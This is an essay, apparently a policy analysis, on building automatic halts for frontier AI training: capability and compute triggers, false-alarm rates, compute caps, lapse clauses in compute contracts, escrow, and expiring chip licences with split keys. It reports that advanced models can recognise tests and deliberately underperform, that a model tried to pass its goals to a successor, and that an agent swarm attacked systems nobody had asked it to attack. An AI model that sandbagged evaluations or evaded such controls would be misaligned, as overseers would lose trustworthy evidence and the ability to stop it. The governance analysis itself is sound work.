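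Suppose the developer instead writes this rule. On the first day of each quarter, a named outside laboratory gives the newest model 100 tasks, drawn at random from a secret collection. Training halts if the model completes 60 or more, or if the laboratory has filed no result within 14 days. Nobody has to judge the danger when the result arrives, because the people who chose the tasks and the number 60 have already done so. Without the condition about missing results, the developer could avoid a halt by delaying the test.

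The clause also has to specify which version of the model counts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the developer gives an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The auditor could then check that the model in use is the one the developer tested.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that completes 65% of such tasks in the long run has about a 12% chance of scoring below 60 on a random hundred of them. If the developer could take the test five times with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, its chance of escaping the halt would be nearly half.

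### What the trigger could measure

A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger, but testers usually have to use a substitute for the ideal test. For weapons advice, Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal experiment in which people with no expertise would try to make and release a weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers might have people do laboratory work on a harmless organism or, more often, ask the model questions about biology. Most of these tasks are easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous in this way, but a good result doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

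As models have improved, some very hard tests have gone from almost unsolved to almost completely solved in little more than a year. Once every new model scores near the top, a test can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The developer must then halt for all of them or write a harder test, which requires a new judgment about what counts as dangerous.

A test score can overstate or understate what a model can do. The model may have memorised answers to similar questions, or it might do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools than the testers gave it. Since 2025 several research groups have found that advanced models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some deliberately underperform when a high score seems likely to have unwelcome consequences. A developer could also deliberately train a model to underperform. AI Futures Project's *How to pace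 the US frontier* suggests that auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of the deception.

Training compute is easier to measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before a run begins, so the trigger can fire before most of the money is spent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates compute thresholds as facing no technological hurdles and capability thresholds as still needing significant work. For several years compute was also a fair guide to ability. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could track the chips and energy a company was buying, and that scaling laws roughly predicted a model's performance from the resources used to train it.

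Compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), a limit set at the right level today would be eight times too high in three years. A developer can also split one large run into several smaller ones. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using training compute to filter which models get further scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the filter.

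An incident is better evidence than a test score that a model can do harm outside the laboratory, but it may come too late. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei gave this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. A trigger based on incidents also gives a company a reason to hide them or describe them as less serious than they were.

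An outside evaluator's finding could also trigger the halt, which would move the decision from the developer to the evaluator. AI Futures Project proposes several assessors with the same access as employees, each of whom estimates the risk of letting the company continue for a set period. The company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Suppose three assessors with equal weight estimate 0.4%, 0.6% and 2.6%. The average is 1.2%, so the company would have to halt, even though two of the three put the risk well below the limit. If the rule used the median, 0.6%, the company could continue. Evaluators can respond to new dangers that no fixed test covers, but a company can pressure them or control what they see.

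The last option is a safety certificate that expires. If nobody renews it by a set date, the developer halts, so disagreement or delay triggers the halt, just as it triggers sanctions under the UN snapback. Anyone can check whether the date has passed, but the certificate is only as good as the standard for renewing it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If so, an honest certifier might refuse every such model, and one that gave in to pressure would approve them without good grounds.

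A fixed waiting period removes the need for the certificate. Under annawang's proposal, a developer could use a new model internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after filing the model's hash. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. But the rule covers only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so someone still has to measure capability.

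| Trigger | How well it tracks danger | How a developer could game it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Fairly well, while the tasks resemble the danger | Train the model to underperform, or repeat the test | Fast, as models learn to complete every task |
| Training compute | Roughly, and less well as methods improve | Split a run, or report it as something else | Fast, unless someone keeps lowering the limit |
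| Incident | Well, but only after something has gone wrong | Hide it, or describe it as minor | Slowly |
| Outside evaluator's finding | As well as the evaluator can judge | Withhold information, or put pressure on the evaluator | Slowly |
| Expired certificate | As well as the renewal standard does | Put pressure on the certifier before the deadline | Slowly, if the standard changes at each renewal |

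### How often the alarm would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose 10% of tested models are dangerous, and a model fails the test by scoring too high. Suppose also that 80% of dangerous models fail, along with 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones would fail. Of those 170 alarms, 80, or 47%, would be true.

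The table shows what happens to these 1,000 models if the designer changes the rule or a model hides its ability. The rows with two tests assume that the tests err independently. For the compute filter, suppose that 300 of the models are large enough to need testing, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones.

| Rule or change | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Dangerous models missed |
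|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| Halt only if the model fails two tests | 64 | 9 | 88% | 36 |
| Halt if the model fails either of two tests | 96 | 171 | 36% | 4 |
| Test only models above a compute filter | 72 | 21 | 77% | 28 |
| One test, but half the dangerous models it would catch hide their ability | 40 | 90 | 31% | 60 |

Requiring two failures removes most of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that get through. The compute filter removes about three quarters of the false alarms and lets through only eight more dangerous models. Its advantage depends on few dangerous models being small, and more of them will be small as training methods improve.

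Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each test of a safe model has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a developer that tests four safe models a year has a 34% chance of at least one that year and a 57% chance over two years. If it tests the same model four times, the results may not be independent. A model that fails because it has memorised the answers will probably fail again, so repeating the same test won't clear it, though a different kind of test might.

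Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous, but it should rise as models improve. If it reached half, 89% of alarms would be true, but a pass would be less reassuring. When one model in ten is dangerous, only about 2% of those that pass are dangerous, compared with 18% when one in two is. So even if the test's accuracy stays the same, the main problem shifts from false alarms to dangerous models that pass.

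A developer deciding whether to bind itself to a test whose alarms are true 47% of the time should consider how much harm a mistaken halt would do. Anyone proposing an automatic halt should at least publish estimates of how often the test raises false alarms and how often it misses real dangers. Testers could learn something about missed dangers by training a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then checking whether the test finds it.

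### Compute caps or capability thresholds

Some researchers want to restrict AI research without waiting for a danger to appear. The AI Futures Project favours a compute cap, which limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make models more capable. This differs from a threshold on the size of a single training run. The cap applies all the time, so nobody has to notice when a model becomes dangerous.

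In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. In their example of a company's report, that research uses 64%, so the cap would cut it by about three quarters. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or do safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI self-improvement by a year, which they think would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

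Amodei mentioned compute limits and capability thresholds as possible methods in September 2026, but by the end of November he preferred thresholds. Under his proposal, a qualified agency could block a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows companies down. A company that found a much safer way to train would get no benefit from it under a compute limit.

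Westover replies that stopping at a threshold is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than he expected. A company may also cause harm before it reaches the threshold, for instance if someone steals its research methods. AI Futures Project adds that by the time everyone agrees a model has reached an important milestone, models may already have passed more dangerous ones.

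It also argues that cheating on a compute cap is easier to prove. An auditor can compare a company's records with what its chips were doing, but it is hard to show that an assessor's estimate of risk was biased. A government that wanted to punish one company could do so more easily through a harsh risk assessment than through a cap that applied to every company. Lifland thinks decisions to block particular models will inevitably involve disputed judgments, given the current state of the science of risk assessment. He still agrees with Amodei that the government should have the power to block models.

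Measuring compute use also involves judgment. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit this is hard to define precisely. A company could describe capability research as safety research, or have an outside firm generate training data and send it back. Larsen and Dean think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability work might really be using 21%.

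The AI Futures Project itself made the best argument for Amodei's side in an earlier proposal. It wrote in August that a well-run risk-based system would be better than a fixed compute share. A fixed share causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, when delay is less useful. It also wouldn't require a company to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, which the company should do. So the disagreement is largely about whether anyone can run a risk-based system competently while companies are pressing for approval.

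An automatic halt can combine a compute cap with a capability trigger. AI Futures Project suggests adjusting compute shares as measured capabilities rise, and points out that a company required to spend all its compute on serving outside customers has in effect paused. A developer could therefore cap the share of compute it uses for other purposes at 15%, with the cap falling to zero when a capability test reaches the trigger. The cap would limit how far models could advance if the test missed a danger, and auditors could confirm that the halt had begun.

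A cap on AI R&D compute could also be combined with a delay before a company may use its newest models for AI research. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge the cap about as good as the delay or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the delay's benefits last longer.

### How Anthropic has judged its own thresholds

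In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its framework required for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in earlier models but could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards without having established that the model had the ability.

"We cannot rule it out" is a sensitive trigger. It suits tests that are easier than causing the real harm, but it will also produce many false alarms. Anthropic could accept false alarms because they led to tighter security and more blocked answers, and it could still sell the model. If the same finding had required a halt, its managers would have had a much stronger reason to look for one more test that ruled the danger out.

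Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI is speeding up AI development. It applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of the progress it expected, rather than what it had observed so far.

A threshold that accounts for expected progress can trigger a halt before the danger arrives. But it relies on a forecast rather than a measurement, and honest forecasters can disagree. To make such a threshold automatic, the developer would have to choose the forecaster in advance and accept their forecast.

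### Vague thresholds and precise ones

Words such as "substantial" and "significant" let a threshold cover dangers that its writers did not foresee, but they also give a company room to argue when the threshold matters most. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a similar problem for developers that promise to pause depending on what rivals do. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. Managers who want to continue don't need to prove that a model is safe if they can make the evidence look unclear for long enough.

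A numerical trigger leaves less to argue about, but the number may be wrong. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft proposal from Anthropic would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which Amodei considered serious enough to justify slowing the whole industry, would not have triggered a rule that required that much actual harm. The proposal covers threatened harm, so someone has to estimate what a model might do, and even with an exact threshold, two experts could easily put the damage at $200 million and $5 billion.

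The precise version is still the better choice for a halt that has to start by itself, provided that the developer can correct it. The rules must allow corrections without letting managers use them to avoid a halt. One solution is to let the developer raise the threshold only with six months' notice, so that managers who expect to fail next month's test gain nothing by changing it now. Changes that make the trigger more sensitive could take effect at once. If the threshold turns out to be far too low, the developer may have to tolerate false alarms for up to six months.

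## Making compute contracts lapse

Even a well-written trigger has no effect unless it is connected to something training needs. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so their rental contracts could include a lapse clause, which would suspend or end training capacity when the trigger fires. The developer would then lose the use of the chips without having to decide to halt.

No AI compute contract is publicly known to contain such a clause. One could exist, since companies keep most of these contracts confidential. Anthropic published several financing and leasing agreements with its October stock-market filing but blacked out large parts of them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

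### What existing contracts allow

In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, and that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal. Under the October terms (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026), Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or before March 2027 on the other.

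SpaceX wanted the short exit for commercial reasons. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had asked for it in case compute became very scarce and it needed the chips back, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and that it could easily find other customers.

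A right to terminate makes halting cheaper, because Anthropic can stop paying 90 days after it gives notice, but it doesn't make continuing harder. After a dangerous test result, someone at Anthropic or SpaceX would still have to decide to give notice while both companies were earning money from the chips. If a model failed its test in December 2026, Anthropic could not leave the first agreement before April or the second before the end of May. It could train on SpaceX's chips until then, and on another provider's chips afterwards.

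Anthropic's contracts with the largest cloud companies are much harder to leave. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) adds that Anthropic can end any of these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. A lapse clause would be more useful in these contracts, since it could reduce Anthropic's bills during a halt as well as stop the training.

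Some compute contracts already depend on outside events. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a data centre. Google has a weaker protection in its contract for SpaceX's chips. If SpaceX missed a delivery date, Google could choose to terminate or to take fewer chips at a lower fee (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). The Lambda term is closer to a lapse clause because it requires no such choice. A developer would only need to change the trigger from a missing lease to a dangerous test result.

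The nearest thing to a safety clause is Musk's written remark that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the deal's announcement did not mention this right and that it is unclear whether the contract does. Even if it does, Musk's description does not specify what counts as harm or who decides. SpaceX also trains a competing model, so it would have a commercial reason to find that harm had occurred.

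### A model lapse clause

The table compares the SpaceX agreements with a clause that would trigger a halt automatically. The periods and percentages in the last column are illustrative.

| Term | SpaceX agreements, as disclosed | Model lapse clause |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Anthropic and SpaceX | The developer, the provider and an outside trustee with no financial interest in either |
| Event | None; either side may decide to leave | The testing laboratory certifies that a model has reached the capability threshold, or files no result within 14 days of the test date |
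| Capacity covered | All of it | All training on the provider's chips; the developer may still serve customers with existing models |
| Notice | 90 days, after the initial period | None from either company; training access ends 72 hours after the certificate, which leaves time to save the run |
| Payments | No reduction disclosed during the notice period | Half the usual fee for idle chips for 90 days, then nothing; the minimum purchase falls to match |
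| Restart | No procedure disclosed | Access returns when the laboratory certifies that the developer has met conditions written into the contract |
| Buying elsewhere | No restriction disclosed | The developer, its affiliates and any later owner may not do the suspended training anywhere else |
| Changes | The two companies can agree them, as they did between May and October | Only with the trustee's written consent |

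The provider has to act on the certificate without first asking whether the laboratory was right. If the developer could dispute the test before losing access, it could keep training until the dispute ended. Banks follow the same rule with letters of credit. A bank pays when it receives the correct documents and leaves the buyer and seller to argue about the goods later.

The clause needs to specify which kinds of capacity it covers. Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity* (2026) distinguishes on-demand services, reserved machines, discounts for committed use and blocks of capacity bought in advance. If the clause covered only a reserved block, the developer could rent on-demand chips from the same provider the next day.

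The ban on buying elsewhere has to cover affiliates and later owners, or the developer could move the training to a sister company. Compute contracts already contain similar terms. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), they often prohibit a customer from transferring the contract without the provider's consent, and many treat a change in who controls the customer as a transfer.

Splitting the cost of idle chips gives both companies a reason to accept the clause. Terms.Law suggests something similar for businesses that buy AI services: if the law or a government order interrupts the service for longer than a stated time, the customer stops paying. For a contract worth $3.1 billion a month, a 90-day suspension at half the fee would cost the provider up to about $4.7 billion, less if it could rent the chips to someone else. If the provider expected a 10% chance each year of one suspension,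 it would need to charge about 1.3% more to cover this loss. At the 34% yearly chance of a false alarm calculated earlier for four tests of safe models, it would need to charge over 4% more. An inaccurate trigger therefore raises the contract's price even in years without a suspension.

### Why both companies would want to waive it

Suppose the trigger has fired, and continuing to train is worth $3 billion a month to the developer and $1 billion a month to the provider, which would otherwise lose fees. Together they would gain $4 billion a month by waiving the clause, or $12 billion over a three-month halt, and without the trustee nobody could stop them from waiving it.

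Changing the fees doesn't remove this gain, because fees only move money from one company to the other. If the provider could rent the chips to another customer at the same price, it would gain nothing from a waiver, but the developer would still gain $3 billion a month and could pay the provider to agree. A forfeit paid to the provider wouldn't work either, since the provider could promise to give it back. The forfeit has to go to an outsider and exceed the $4 billion a month that the two companies gain together. A forfeit of $3.5 billion a month would be more than the developer's own gain, but the provider could contribute $600 million towards it and both companies would still gain.

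OpenAI and Microsoft have already removed a clause from their contract that depended on a capability threshold. Microsoft's rights once depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An independent panel would have decided whether OpenAI had reached it, according to iClarified (2026). On 27 February 2026 the companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments no longer depended on its technical progress, and Willison (2026) concluded that the clause was gone. This was at least their third revision of the contract since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

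The two companies deleted that clause before the panel had anything to judge, and the panel apparently had no power to stop them. So an independent panel offers little protection if it can only judge whether the trigger has been met. The deletion isn't evidence that either company was careless about safety, because the clause divided commercial rights and was never meant to halt anything.

Renegotiation is also the quickest way to correct a false alarm. If the test was faulty, waiving the clause saves $4 billion a month and harms nobody. But the companies would save the same amount by waiving it after a correct alarm, so their agreement to waive it is no evidence that the alarm was false.

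### Four ways to prevent a waiver

**Requiring a trustee's consent** is the most direct remedy, because the two companies could not waive the clause by themselves, however much they would gain. The trustee should be free to lift the suspension if the evidence shows that the test was wrong. It should not be allowed to accept money for doing so, and with $4 billion a month at stake, someone may well offer a bribe. A fixed salary, a second signature and a public notice of every waiver request would make secret payments harder. The trustee also needs a deadline, since each month it spends reviewing a false alarm costs the companies $4 billion.

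**Money in escrow.** The developer could deposit more than $12 billion with an escrow agent before the contract begins. The agent would return the money if the developer halted for three months, and pay it to an outsider otherwise. The deposit would cost about $600 million a year if it earned 4% and the developer borrowed the money at 9%, the rate on Anthropic's notes from Broadcom in normal conditions. Escrow agreements commonly let the agent release the money when both parties tell it to. The clause has to exclude this, or the developer and the provider could cancel the forfeit together. The recipient must also be unable to waive the forfeit or pass the money back, so a national treasury would probably be safer than a small charity.

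**Matching clauses.** Anthropic manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool" from several suppliers, according to the prospectus passage that Rijo (2026) quotes in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Suppose a developer rents equal amounts from four providers and uses half of its compute for training. If one or two providers ban training, the developer loses nothing, because it can serve customers on their chips and train on the others. A third ban halves its training, and a fourth stops it.

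The contracts should therefore all depend on the same certificate, much as a default on one loan often counts as a default on others. The clauses could also take effect only once providers of nearly all the developer's compute have signed, so that no provider risks losing business by signing first. Matching clauses don't prevent renegotiation, because in this example the developer could resume all its training by persuading any two of the four providers to waive the clause.

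**Lenders' covenants.** A covenant is a promise to a lender, and breaking it can allow the lender to demand early repayment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes deals in which investors lend to a separate company that owns the chips or the data centre, which repays them from the customer's rent. Those lenders could require the developer to halt when the trigger fired. If there were hundreds of lenders and most had to agree to a waiver, it would be slow to obtain, as with Schelling's house buyer who bets with many people at once. But lenders would usually want to grant the waiver, because a developer that keeps selling better models is more likely to pay its rent. They would reliably enforce the halt only if they expected the dangerous model to cost them more than the halt, for instance because a disaster would lead governments to close the data centre.

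The trustee is the strongest of these remedies. A developer that can afford the deposit should add escrow, which also discourages the developer from ignoring the clause and training elsewhere. Neither the trustee nor escrow works well without matching clauses.

### What a court would enforce

American courts generally enforce an agreed payment for breaking a contract if it was a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and refuse to enforce one meant to punish. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether the payment is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Under either test, a $12 billion forfeit for continuing to train would be hard to defend if the compute provider were the only other party, because the provider earns more when the developer continues. The people whom further training might harm are not parties to the contract,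 and nobody can estimate their loss with much confidence.

The developer could instead agree to buy the right to continue at a price of $12 billion. Courts look past labels, so they might still treat the payment as a penalty. Suspending access to chips is legally safer, because the rules on penalties mainly concern money or property forfeited for breaking a contract. If the contract allows training on certain chips only while no certificate is in force, the developer can lose access without breaking the contract.

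A member of the public usually can't sue to enforce a contract between two companies. American law lets outsiders sue if the parties intended the contract to benefit them, but commercial contracts often expressly rule this out. Even intended beneficiaries can lose their rights if the parties amend the contract before the beneficiaries have accepted those rights, relied on them or sued. The model clause therefore makes the trustee a party. The contract should also give the trustee enough money to go to court and the right to ask for an order stopping the training, since damages after a disaster would do little good.

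Bankruptcy could weaken these terms. When an American company files for bankruptcy, its suppliers generally need the court's permission to take property back or end a contract. A provider that received the certificate the next day might have to wait for a judge before it could cut off training. The bankrupt developer could also reject the contract, which might leave the trustee with a claim for money instead of an enforceable ban on buying compute elsewhere. Money already in escrow is probably safer, because the developer usually has a right to get it back only if the developer meets the agreed conditions. A long halt makes bankruptcy more likely, so reducing the fees during a suspension also helps keep the clause enforceable.

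### Providers that are also investors and rivals

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose from a halt. Suppose a provider owns 12% of the developer, the limit that Anthropic's agreements generally place on Amazon's stake. If continuing is worth $3 billion a month to the developer, the provider's share is $360 million, on top of the $1 billion it gains in fees, so it would waive the clause without being paid.

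A provider that is also a rival might gain from the halt. If its own AI business earned an extra $2 billion a month while the developer was stopped, it would be $640 million a month better off enforcing the clause. But the developer could still pay it $1 billion a month for a waiver, and both would gain. Such a provider also has a reason to want false alarms, so it should have no part in running the test or choosing the laboratory. Because the clause would be an agreement between competitors to stop one of them from training, it could raise the antitrust problem described earlier.

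The investors' own financing agreements could make a halt more expensive. Anthropic can draw Amazon's further financing only as it reaches milestones for compute capacity. Google's depends on revenue targets and on conditions under other compute agreements, and Google can delay the money tied to the revenue targets. Zinner notes that Anthropic had historically exceeded those targets, but a developer in a long halt might miss them and could then lose access to the money when it most needed it. The financing agreements would need a matching term under which a certified suspension extends every deadline.

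### Developers that own their data centres

A lapse clause works only if a supplier can cut the developer off. Google owns much of the compute it uses to train its models, and SpaceX has trained Grok in its own data centre. If only the developers that rent compute had to halt, those that own it could keep training, and could also rent the idle chips unless the contracts prevented it.

Anthropic expects capacity it equips itself to make up a growing share of its compute spending, so it may need suppliers less. According to Forlini, outside companies will still provide the sites and power, run the data centres and lease Anthropic the compute. Each lease could contain a lapse clause, though the data centre operators would need a reliable way to distinguish training from serving customers.

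A developer that owns its data centres could move them into a separate company and rent them back under a lapse clause. But as long as it controlled that company, it could rewrite the lease whenever it liked. To prevent this, the trustee would have to hold a special share with a veto over changes to the lease and over any sale of the chips back to the developer. Even then, the developer's staff might have physical access to the machines, and if they kept the training run going, the trustee could do little in the first few hours.

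## Using escrowed keys and chip licences to stop training

A developer whose staff control the machines could keep training while a trustee was still seeking a court order. To prevent this, the developer could set up training beforehand to require a cryptographic key that it does not have. In key escrow, outside parties hold such a key, or shares of it, and release or withhold it under agreed rules. The key can lock the model's weights or the chips that train it.

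### Locking the weights

During a training run, a developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that point. If the machines fail, the run can restart from the latest checkpoint. If the checkpoints were encrypted and only outside holders had the key, the developer's staff would still have the files after a halt but could not read them, and would have to start the run again from the beginning.

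This lock doesn't protect the weights while the chips are working on them, because the chips need them in readable form and an engineer could copy them then. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that current hardware can already protect weights. Protecting a large training run is harder because frontier runs use hundreds or thousands of chips. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that on NVIDIA's H100 AI chip, this protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips.

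The holders also can't take a key back. If they release it at the start of a three-month run and the trigger fires after one month, they can't stop the remaining two months of training. The developer could lock each month's checkpoint with a new key, but its own engineers could change the software that does this. A lock on the chips would be harder for them to remove.

### Splitting the key

A single holder could lose the key or sell it. Giving copies to several people guards against loss, but any one of them could then misuse it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open it. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses a curve instead of padlocks.

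Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to rebuild it. A computer picks a random parabola whose value at zero is 7, such as *q*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives each holder one point on it. The values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one parabola passes through any three of these points, so any three holders can find it and calculate its value at zero. For the first three holders, the calculation is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7.

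Two holders can't work out the secret, because for every possible secret, some parabola passes through both their points and has that value at zero. Real systems use a very large secret and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely. To require *k* holders instead of three, the computer picks a curve that *k* points determine.

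A developer that saw the whole key once could keep it. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine rebuilds the key from any three executives' cards, signs the cheque and destroys its copy. A machine that did this for an AI halt would have to be outside the developer's control. Newer methods avoid the problem by letting the holders sign jointly without ever assembling the key. The holders can also replace their shares by drawing a new curve with the same value at zero, so a thief who steals one share this year and two next year cannot combine them.

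Organisations already rely on split keys. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* describes how any five of seven holders can rebuild the root key for DNSSEC, a system that protects internet addresses from forgery. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts in such systems, needed all three of its trustees to decrypt the votes in its 2025 election. One trustee lost his key, so the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The journalist Graham Turner reported that the association then decided to require only two of the three trustees.

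### Why the licence has to expire

If training runs until the holders send a stop signal, the developer gains from anything that delays the signal, such as a lawsuit, an absent holder or a cut cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore proposes chips that stop unless they have recently received permission to run.

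Suppose the trigger fires on 10 March and the developer persuades a court to forbid the holders from acting during the case. If the holders had to send a stop signal, training would continue throughout. If the chips' licence expired on 31 March, training would stop that day unless the court also ordered the holders to sign a new one. Only the expiring licence makes a halt the default, as the UN snapback did for sanctions.

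Adapted to three of five holders, the renewal in Petrie's design works like this:

1. The chip starts with a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The developer sends the number to the holders and asks for a licence.
3. If no halt is in force, three holders sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
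5. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old licence. The public key can confirm a signature but can't create one, so a thief who took the chip apart would find no secret in it.

A chip could have thousands of these locks, each controlling a small circuit that the chip needs to work properly. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging anything else. Petrie calculates that 10,000 locks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

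An earlier and less secure design changes only the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) gives the example of a licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A developer that expected a halt might save up licences, so he suggests issuing more only after it proves it has used the old ones.

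The longer the licence, the longer training could continue after the trigger fired, up to almost a month with monthly licences. Daily licences would stop it sooner, but people could not sign them all. A million chips with a thousand locks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion signatures a day. *Resourced Authority* (2026) separates a slow process, in which people decide what to allow, from a fast one, in which the chip enforces the limit without contacting anyone. A developer's key-holders could likewise decide once a month whether their computers should keep issuing daily licences, and stop them from issuing any more as soon as the trigger fired.

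### Three of five holders

Suppose at least three of the five holders must renew a licence every month, each is available 95% of the time, and their absences are unrelated. The renewal fails by accident if three or more holders are absent. There are ten ways to choose three absent holders, so the chance that exactly three are absent is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11%. Adding the chance that four or five are absent brings the total to about 0.12%. Over twelve monthly renewals, the chance of at least one accidental halt is about 1.4%.

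Suppose also that someone has a 10% chance of bribing or threatening each holder into complying. The chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%, and three are enough to renew a licence that should have been refused. Three could also block a licence that should have been renewed, because the other two would be too few to renew it.

| Holders needed | Accidental failure of one renewal | At least one accident in 12 renewals | Enough suborned to renew wrongly | Enough suborned to block wrongly |
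|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 46% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 0.04% | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 24% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 95% | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four of the five holders makes bribery much harder but creates about a one-in-four chance of an accidental halt each year. The developer could reduce that risk by requesting each renewal a week early, so that the holders have time to try again. If only three of the five are required, the chance that two independent attempts both fail is about one in 750,000.

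These figures are too optimistic if the same event can affect several holders. If there were a 1% chance each month that a network failure or court order would stop all five from signing, the yearly chance of an accidental halt would be at least 11%, however many signatures the developer required. The holders should therefore work in different countries and use different equipment. Each holder also has to be fairly honest. If each had a 30% chance of being corrupted, there would be a 16% chance of three or more being corrupted.

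An accidental halt of this kind should do little harm, because the developer can save a checkpoint and wait a few days for the key holders. Losing the key to encrypted weights would be much worse, since nobody could read the weights again. Unless someone might steal the weights, it is safer to keep them readable and use the key only for licences.

### What exists in late 2026

The parts of this system are at very different stages.

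| Component | State in late 2026 | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys split among several holders | In use | Only if training needs the key |
| Cloud providers that cut off a customer | In use | Yes, on rented chips |
| Software that reports where chips are | In use on more than 100,000 chips | No |
| Software that distinguishes AI training from other work | Research prototype | Not by itself |
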